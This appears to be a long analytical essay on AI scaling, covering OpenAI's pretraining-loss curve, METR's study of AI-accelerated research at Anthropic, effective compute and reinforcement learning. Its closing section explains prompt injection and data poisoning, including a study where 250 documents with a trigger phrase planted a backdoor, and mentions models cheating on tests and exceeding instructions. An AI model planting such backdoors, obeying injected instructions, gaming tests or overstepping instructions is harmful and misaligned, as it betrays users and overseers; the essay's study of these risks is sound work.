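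The change of token list could have distorted the older part of the graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a list of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubled it for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. If the new list fits 5% more code into each token, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 is equivalent to 0.959 on the new list, and OpenAI made more progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the graph shows. That would make the bend slightly less sharp but wouldn't remove it, because the loss also stayed nearly flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, after the switch, and then dropped.

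Leaked code is a more serious worry. If OpenAI had begun training on newer code from the same projects, its models would predict the snapshot better without being any better at other things. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same token list. No OpenAI model before 2026 came near that. This is only a partial check, because Microsoft has unusually close ties to OpenAI, as its access to the test set shows. But since a second company's model reached a similar loss, a leak confined to OpenAI's training data is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

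Neither check shows that the models improved equally at everything. Both companies may have trained on a larger share of code in 2026, which would have made loss fall faster on code than on prose. Researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Somewhat reassuringly, METR finds that Anthropic's losses, which come from different data, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

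### Two years of work arriving at once

Even a real acceleration may be a poor guide to the future. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the acceleration. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's count, another five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large run, which usually takes three or four months. In that time OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it had built up but not yet put into pretraining.

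Anthropic's curve fits this account. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's stayed flat, so Anthropic had less catching up to do and its curve bends less.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.152 nats in about three years and eight months, or 0.041 nats a year. That is almost twice the rate of the flat years and about a quarter of the rate since February 2026. OpenAI gives a similar explanation but adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Gw's account gives no reason to expect that contribution to fade.

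The bend is harder to interpret because broad measures of ability don't show one. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's best model scored 150.0 in August 2025, 155.1 in December and 161.7 in April 2026. That is a gain of 5 points in four months and then nearly 7 in a little over four, and each score has a margin of two or three points either way. These scores are consistent with a moderate acceleration but not a sevenfold one.

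A METR research note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), offers a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens in a row to work something out. Improving the second skill raises benchmark scores but hardly changes loss. If OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from the second skill and its progress in 2026 more from the first, the capability index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

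METR presents this as a hypothesis, but an older result supports part of it. Epoch AI looked for the effect of reasoning models on four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time those models arrived. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a programming test called WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so there is less to gain from working at length.

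If the hypothesis is right, the index scores alone can't show how much lower loss contributed. If the index would have risen in 2026 anyway through more reinforcement learning, the lower loss added little that the index can detect. But if gains from reinforcement learning were becoming harder to get, the lower loss may have kept the index on its trend.

### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematics results are the best evidence that something changed at the lower losses. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the solutions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. He had worked in the field and found it "deeply surreal" to watch.

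From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In early December, Techkoll also reported that an OpenAI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. According to that conjecture, a four-dimensional space that can be stretched and bent into a sphere can always be turned into one smoothly, without creases.

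Mathematicians could not solve these problems, so by any account the results crossed a practical threshold. OpenAI was looking for this ability but did not know when it would come, so the timing was a surprise even if the ability itself was not.

It is harder to tell whether the ability itself jumped. An almost complete proof earns no credit on a list of open problems, so a score of zero can hide real progress. Suppose that OpenAI had 50 problems of equal difficulty and that the previous model solved none. Its true success rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. An ordinary tenfold step, with errors shrinking by 30%, would raise that to about 14%, or seven problems out of 50. Seven famous proofs would seem like a sudden jump to anyone reading the thread. OpenAI hasn't said how many problems it posed or how many attempts each model had, so outsiders can't rule out steady improvement.

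Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts that the lower loss caused it, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by giving the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, whose loss is about 0.82, the same post-training and time to think, then testing it on the same problems. If it solved nearly as many, the lower loss would explain little of the improvement.

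Existing benchmarks can't replace that experiment because they leave too little room above the best scores to measure how much a model with a lower loss has improved. GPT-6 Astra already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software.

Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra's top scores on most of the benchmarks OpenAI chose are similar to those of Anthropic's best models, though it reaches them at a much lower price. Most of the feedback he collected was negative, mainly because the model is poor at working out what its user wants. Reception was a bad guide to GPT-4.5 and may be here too. But two of OpenAI's large advances in pretraining have now produced models that many people did not enjoy using, which suggests that a lower loss doesn't by itself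 make a model more useful for ordinary work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months with this model. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 AECI points a year, eight months of progress is about nine points. GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o was about as large but took nine months.

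Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came after Mythos Preview, did not show the same jump. Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Opus 4.6, excluding Mythos Preview, and found that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line. The gap is less than a month of progress and within the error of the fit.

If AI assistance or a better way of doing reinforcement learning had sped up all of Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 should have been above the trend line as well. Its return to the old trend suggests that the cause was specific to Mythos, and size is the obvious candidate. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as an Opus model, which suggests it was about five times as large, provided that Anthropic's profit margin was similar. Alternatively, Anthropic may not have had time to apply the new methods to Opus.

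Outsiders can only guess how Anthropic pretrained Mythos. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance", and it keeps the details secret because they are sensitive. That sounds more like a new method than a larger compute budget, since a developer would have little need for interviews to learn that it had used more chips. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the advance was in pretraining.

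Later models made Mythos look less like an isolated step. METR spent part of the autumn inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and its report includes scores for unreleased models. Those scores rule out the view that Mythos was a single step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue for that view from public models alone. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

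There may also have been a jump at Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data well. There are too few models to tell whether the data show a jump, a bend or both.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a third explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gained the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. On the public Capabilities Index, each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. This would explain a steeper slope better than it would explain a sudden jump, and it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 returned to the old line.

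The public can't choose between these accounts because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR writes that even with full access, much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Mythos shows that a frontier developer can make most of a year's progress in a couple of months, but this doesn't establish that pretraining compute was the reason.

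### Two forecasts for the next step

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

The window is 0.06 to 0.08 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. In his own series, loss fell by 0.073 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and he names a new ability in GPT-4. It fell by half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, for which he names no new ability. Two comparisons are little evidence, but they suggest that a fall as large as the one he has in mind would usually bring something he considers important.

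At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2027 and 0.68 soon after. At the average pace since GPT-4, it would take until 2028.

Whether ten times the compute would be enough depends on the floor. The table assumes that Hoffmann's 30% applies to OpenAI's code and tries three values for the irreducible loss:

| Irreducible loss | Ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's compute | Ten times the unreleased model's compute |
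|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With a floor of 0.65, one tenfold step would not bring the loss into the window from either starting point. The floor could also lie inside the window, in which case no model would ever reach 0.68. Pachocki recognises that progress on the loss will slow near the floor, but he thinks smaller gains will then correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, because a small change in the average loss can hide a large change on a few decisive tokens. But this view also makes the forecast very hard to refute, because he expects new abilities from the fall if the loss drops quickly, and expects each hundredth of a nat to matter more if it drops slowly.

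As it stands, his forecast would fail only if a model reached the window and nobody found anything remarkable about it. Even that would not be decisive, since the model might have an ability that nobody had tested. OpenAI could make the forecast much stronger by naming some candidate abilities now and giving the scores that its models at 0.76 and 0.73 get on them.

Nesov's forecast is more cautious. He thinks a single tenfold increase in pretraining compute may show little, while several together show a great deal. The arithmetic of long tasks supports him. If errors shrink by 30% with each step, success rates on two tasks that start at 0.5% and 8% rise as follows:

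| Tenfold steps | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 8% |
| One | 2.5% | 17% |
| Two | 7% | 29% |
| Three | 16% | 42% |
| Four | 28% | 55% |

The model improves without a jump at any single step. After one step, it still fails the first task almost every time, and few users would notice the change. After four steps, it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, which is enough when someone can check the answers, as mathematicians can.

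GPT-4.5 is the clearest case in Nesov's favour, although its gains on facts and mathematics were larger than expected from this table. The unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 may soon provide another test. Its loss is 4% below GPT-6.2 Astra's, the same fall as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and Pachocki does not connect any new ability with it. If OpenAI releases it, a modest improvement for users would support Nesov, while success on a new class of problems would show that the size of a fall in loss is a poor guide to what a model gains.

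The two forecasts are compatible. Two successive 4% drops would bring GPT-6.2 Astra's loss to 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, so the next model could look ordinary and the one after it could match what he expects.

But these are steps in loss, and Nesov's forecast is about compute. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is more than four successive 4% falls below GPT-4's. If each fall had taken ten times the compute, the run would have needed over 10^29 FLOP, hundreds of times more than any on record. Even if each had taken only three times the compute, as Epoch AI's lower estimate implies for GPT-4.5, the run would have needed about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, around six times the largest documented run. OpenAI probably lowered its models' loss in 2026 largely by means other than more compute.

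## How much of the gain comes from compute

How capable a model becomes with 10^27 FLOP of training depends partly on how it is trained. A better training method reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP, and reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its loss stays the same. Since 2024, these two together have probably improved the leading models more than larger pretraining runs have. If the first model above 10^27 FLOP is much better than its predecessor, the extra compute will be only one of several possible reasons, and the developer will need another experiment to measure how much the compute contributed.

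### Effective compute

Researchers put methods and FLOP on one scale by calculating effective compute, the number of FLOP that an older method would have needed to reach the same loss. If a new method needs m times less compute than the old one, a run of C FLOP has

effective compute = m × C

Suppose m is 3. With 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the new method then produces a base model as good as the old method would have produced with 10^27. With 10^27 FLOP, it produces one as good as the old method would have produced with 3 × 10^27.

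Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It finds that this compute falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If the fall were threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027 would take 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two.

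A new run usually combines more FLOP with a better method. Their contributions to effective compute multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add up, and each has a definite share of the total:

| Increase in FLOP | Gain from the method | Increase in effective compute | Share due to FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 10 times | 100% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 30 times | 68% |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 50% |
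| 10 times | 50 times | 500 times | 37% |

In practice, it is hard to separate gains from compute and gains from algorithmic progress. Epoch AI calls the usual term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because it also covers better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that growth in compute also includes some engineering progress. Keeping chips busy gets harder as they become faster and clusters grow. A developer that stays at 40% of peak speed while its cluster grows sixfold has solved many difficult problems, but to outsiders it seems only to have bought more chips.

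### Magic's 50-fold saving

In September 2026 Magic, a small company, reported a much larger efficiency gain than Epoch AI's yearly figure. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic's base model matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The training run used about half as much compute as GPT-3's and cost around $500,000.

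This is Magic's own account of its work, but it describes the measurement in some detail. Magic trained a series of models with one recipe and measured their loss on text that they had not seen. It used bits per byte of text instead of nats per token, which removes the effect of different token lists. It then fitted a scaling law, read off the compute at which its own recipe would reach a rival's loss, and divided the rival's 6ND compute by that number. The results for three rivals were:

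| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private program code | 48 times | 31 times | 47 times |
| Worked solutions to private mathematics problems | 127 times | 58 times | 15 times |
| Computer science papers | 120 times | 108 times | 69 times |
| Physics papers | 29 times | 29 times | 24 times |
| Mathematics papers | 21 times | 16 times | 22 times |

The spread shows that a recipe has no single efficiency. On worked mathematics solutions, Magic's advantage ranges from 15 to 127 depending on the rival, perhaps because NVIDIA trained Nemotron on more text of that kind. Magic wants to build models for programming and AI research, and gives low priority to subjects such as local news and facts about notable people. Some of its advantage on code and computer science papers probably comes from choosing training data to suit them, which would not improve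 a model's knowledge of local news.

To guard against leaks, Magic removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. Another company, Fireworks, checked the rivals' scores. But the code test includes Magic's own codebase, and nobody outside the company has tested the new model.

Magic's measured advantage also depends on which models it is compared with. Magic cites figures that make Kimi K3 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times as efficient. If these figures can be compared with Magic's own measurements, its 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on code shrinks to about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. How Magic's recipe compares with OpenAI's or Anthropic's is unknown. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* makes a similar objection to efficiency estimates that start from Grok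 3 or Llama. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models can match them with less compute without being much more efficient than the best models of the time.

Magic attributes the saving to tens of changes to the model's design, the training program and the data, whose effects multiply. Thirty changes that each saved 14% would be enough. It also found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones, so the saving might be different at 10^27 FLOP. For example, if the reducible loss falls as C^−0.15 under the old method, a 50-fold saving at 10^23 FLOP would shrink to 27-fold at 10^27 if the loss falls as C^−0.14 under the new method, or grow to 92-fold if it falls as C^−0.16. It is hard to measure the exponent that precisely with small runs.

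Even a 10-fold saving in compute would equal the step from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and a 50-fold saving would equal 1.7 such steps. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million. Its loss was 4% lower on code and 9% lower on the mathematics solutions.

### Anthropic's faster progress

IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in AI capabilities to better algorithms, not just more compute. He also says progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which fits his claim, but he doesn't say how much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from compute.

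METR had seen more of the evidence than any other outsider. It studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and received data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the efficiency of the company's algorithms. It also held about 15 interviews, by its own account, which Mowshowitz quotes.

In METR's main measurement, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to these models.

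METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithms. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, it said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Compute can still contribute to progress even if it did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that growing compute used to add one point a month to a model's score and better methods added another. If compute still adds one and methods now add three, the score rises twice as fast as before, and compute accounts for a quarter of the gain.

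METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls the number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only a fifth without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

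Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times as much research labour. If compute grows along with labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share of the gain, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

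Tadepalli infers the growth in experiments from Anthropic's incentives, so his estimate of the exact share is no more certain than METR's. But he identifies a way for compute to drive progress without any single run getting larger. Kaplan's remark about how much of Anthropic's compute goes into experiments supports his argument.

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was only late to large-scale reinforcement learning, AI assistance may not be the main cause. When OpenAI's pace rose in 2024, nobody attributed it to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. METR's finding about compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total compute keeps growing at the same rate.

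METR may have overestimated the acceleration, because the AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If further automation is already speeding up the research, the estimate may instead be too low.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's roughly 100-page report. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that an exact account of the causes could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is weak evidence that methods mattered more than the number of chips, since competitors would learn little from hearing that Anthropic had bought more hardware.

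### Equal loss, different ability

Effective compute, defined by loss, leaves out whatever happens after pretraining. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI shows how much that can be. He compared the pretraining losses of several models with their AECI scores, which IT之家 reports as follows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
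| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002 nats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 gained the same amount over GPT-4o, but from a larger pretraining run. Kaplan points out that a limit on pretraining loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable.

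Anthropic calculated these scores with its own version of the index, but the public version agrees where the two overlap. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0, and the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Kaplan calls Claude 3.6 Sonnet, at 134.3.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived, although the loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat at the time.

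Kaplan's comparison shows that developers made a large gain in measured ability without a better base model, at least by OpenAI's measure of loss. Compute may still have been important, because reinforcement learning uses it too. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for reinforcement learning on o1 and o3. Both models also use more compute on each question than GPT-4o does, because they reason at length.

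The benchmarks may exaggerate how general that gain was. Developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How much a model can learn from success and failure

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. He compares how much information a model can get from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Choosing one token from a list of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess most of the text, and Ord estimates that it then learns about 3 bits from each token.

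Reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord assumes that a typical attempt takes 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and a million for long tasks with many actions, so the model learns at most 0.0001 or 0.000001 bits per token, respectively. He concludes that the switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning cut the information gained per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

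For example, a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token might get 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and another 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Pretraining takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so it covers 17 trillion tokens, which contain about 6 terabytes of information at 3 bits each. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per token, because the model must also write the text, so it covers 12.5 trillion tokens. If the model learns at most one bit per attempt, it learns up to 156 megabytes from attempts of 10,000 tokens, or up to 1.6 megabytes from attempts of a million tokens.

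Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A scorer that gives partial credit can provide more than 1 bit. The bits also differ in value, since learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

Kaplan's table is a strong reason to take that last caveat seriously. If the amount of information decided how capable a model became, reinforcement learning could hardly have added 22 points to GPT-4o's score. Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches a narrow range of tasks very well, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. For example, DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a program that played Go better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Ord therefore expects fewer unplanned abilities like those users discovered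 in GPT-3 and GPT-4, and thinks progress on benchmarks will mean less than it used to.

### Why a better base model makes reinforcement learning pay more

If Ord is right, a larger pretraining run still provides breadth that reinforcement learning can't. It may also make reinforcement learning more efficient. Pachocki's view that the later stages bring out abilities already latent in the base model implies this, and Patel explains why in *The sample efficiency black hole*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that succeed, so even with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, the model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution.

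How much the extra compute helps depends on how hard the task is. Suppose that ten times the pretraining compute reduces −ln(success rate) by 30%, in line with the reducible loss. A base model that solved a problem once in a million attempts would then solve it about once in 16,000. With 1,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success would rise from 0.1% to 6%. Each attempt would take about 3.2 times as much compute, because the larger model uses proportionally more parameters per token, but the compute needed for each success would still fall about 20-fold.

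On easier tasks, the larger model uses more compute per success. If the smaller model succeeds 10% of the time, the larger one succeeds only 20% of the time, so it needs half as many attempts per success but 1.6 times as much compute. On these assumptions, the larger model uses less compute per success only on tasks that the smaller one solves less than about 2% of the time. That would make a run of 10^27 FLOP most valuable for problems at the edge of what models can do, such as open problems in mathematics, and a poor choice for routine work that a smaller model can already learn.

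A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to two base models with different losses. Kaplan's comparison instead holds the loss nearly constant and varies the later training. GPT-4.5 doesn't provide a test either, because OpenAI never released a reasoning model that it described as built on GPT-4.5. The reply to Ord is plausible, but nobody has published a direct test of it.

### Crediting a jump to compute

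Suppose that a developer's last model used 10^26 FLOP and its next one uses 10^27 with a method three times as efficient. By Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss, with the old model's set at 100, would be:

| Pretraining compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 84 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 70 | 59 |

The developer will normally have only the models with 100 and 59, and the difference between them reflects both the extra compute and the new method. Training another model with the old method and 10^27 FLOP would double the bill, while training one with the new method and 10^26 FLOP would add only a tenth. The second option also gives a more useful comparison, because the two models trained with the new method would differ only in compute.

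Both models also need the same amount of reinforcement learning, measured either in FLOP or in attempts. Equal FLOP gives the smaller model about 3.2 times as many attempts as the larger one, while an equal number of attempts gives it less than a third of the FLOP. A developer should run the comparison both ways. If the smaller model acquires the new ability with equal FLOP but not with an equal number of attempts, extra reinforcement learning can substitute for the larger pretraining run. If it fails both ways and the larger model succeeds, pretraining compute made the difference for that reinforcement learning method.

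Even if a new training method produces an ability at 10^27 FLOP but not with less compute, the old method might also have failed at 10^27 FLOP, in which case the ability needed both the compute and the better method. Developers can cheaply compare both methods at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to measure how compute and method together affect the loss, but these runs can't show whether an ability that first appears at 10^27 FLOP needed both.

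The comparison will be harder to interpret if AI starts to invent the methods. OpenAI's Pachocki writes that 2027 could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent rush in mathematics. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP might discover a method that lets its successor outperform it with 10^26 FLOP. Compute would then look unimportant if we counted only the successor's FLOP, even though the discovery depended on the larger run.

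## How failures change as models grow

Larger models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, but a run of 10^27 FLOP may not reduce every kind of fault. Gaps in knowledge shrink with scale, while some other errors grow before they shrink. In the largest published test, attackers needed no more poisoned documents to plant a hidden fault in a large model than in a small one. The failures that troubled developers most in 2026, such as cheating on tests and exceeding instructions, seem to come mainly from reinforcement learning, so more pretraining won't necessarily fix them. Even when failures become rarer, they can do more harm in total, because people give more capable models more work, and more important work.

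### Errors that grow and then shrink

In 2022 a group of researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They tested 99 entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They awarded 11 third prizes but no larger ones, because no entry met the criteria for those. The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

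In Resisting Correction, for example, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included. One sentence contains the misspelling "prios". Small models usually copy it, while larger ones more often write "priors". The larger models have learned more about which words normally appear, and they rely on that more than on the instruction. GPT-4 made the same kind of error. Another task redefines π as 462 and requires the model to answer a question using the new value.

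McKenzie and colleagues put the tasks into four groups by likely cause. The last column of the table gives later results from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest.

| Likely cause | Tasks | Accuracy as PaLM grows |
|---|---|---|
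| Memorised text overrides the instruction | 4 | Falls then rises on two, keeps getting worse on two |
| The model imitates bad reasoning in its training text | 1 | Falls then rises |
| An easier task distracts from the real one | 4 | Falls then rises on two, keeps falling on two |
| The worked examples are correct but misleading | 2 | Falls then rises on one, rises throughout on one |

Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shaped curve appears when a task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer. One prompt says that Aaron likes travel and croissants but has cancelled a trip to Paris, and asks which new fact would help explain why, that he likes croissants or that he got an internship. A tiny model guesses, while a somewhat better one may do worse than guessing because it picks the croissants, which match the story. Only a model that can identify the reason for the cancellation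 picks the internship.

Wei's team calls this explanation speculative. The recovery was also often incomplete. On Resisting Correction, the largest PaLM model did about as badly as the smallest, or worse. But a single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on all four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse as it grew.

Performance can also improve with size and then decline, as it did on the contest's Prompt Injection task, where the model has to ignore any instructions inside the text it is processing. Prompt injection has since become a practical security problem, because AI agents read web pages and emails that attackers may have written. The security startup Gray Swan recently tried 15 such attacks on current models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3%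 of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Size alone is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference between models of the same year. Developers now train models specifically to resist these attacks, and Anthropic reports that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 most in this area.

A fault that worsens between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP may keep worsening at 10^27 or start to improve, and the earlier trend isn't enough to predict which. Results from PaLM aren't enough either, because it was trained with only 1/400 of 10^27 FLOP.

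### False statements

False statements once followed the same pattern. Wei's team lists TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, among the tasks where performance fell with model size before it rose. A model needs a lot of training text to pick up popular misconceptions and more to learn that they are false.

Scale now helps a great deal on plain questions of fact. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o failed to answer 62% of questions correctly, compared with 37% for the larger GPT-4.5 and 85% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. These figures count refusals as well as wrong answers, and the models differ in more than size. But the ranking makes sense, because a model can't reason its way to an obscure date it never learned.

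If larger models learn more separate pieces of knowledge, as Michaud's theory holds, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP should learn still more of them. Its remaining errors will concern rarer facts, though, so fewer users will be able to spot them. People also check less as a source becomes more reliable. A user who looks things up when every third answer contains an error will probably stop when only every fiftieth does.

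### Poisoned training data

More text gives a model more facts, but it also gives attackers more places to hide poisoned data. Anyone can publish a web page and hope that developers will collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a larger training set dilutes the poison.

Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack works, the model writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

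The data-poisoning attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the extra clean text didn't protect them.

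If the attack had needed the same share of the training text at every model size, an attacker would have to plant about 56,000 documents in a 10^27 FLOP run on 58 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are still enough, they would make up only one token in every 140 million. Nobody knows whether 250 would be enough, since Souly's largest model used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the compute in such a run.

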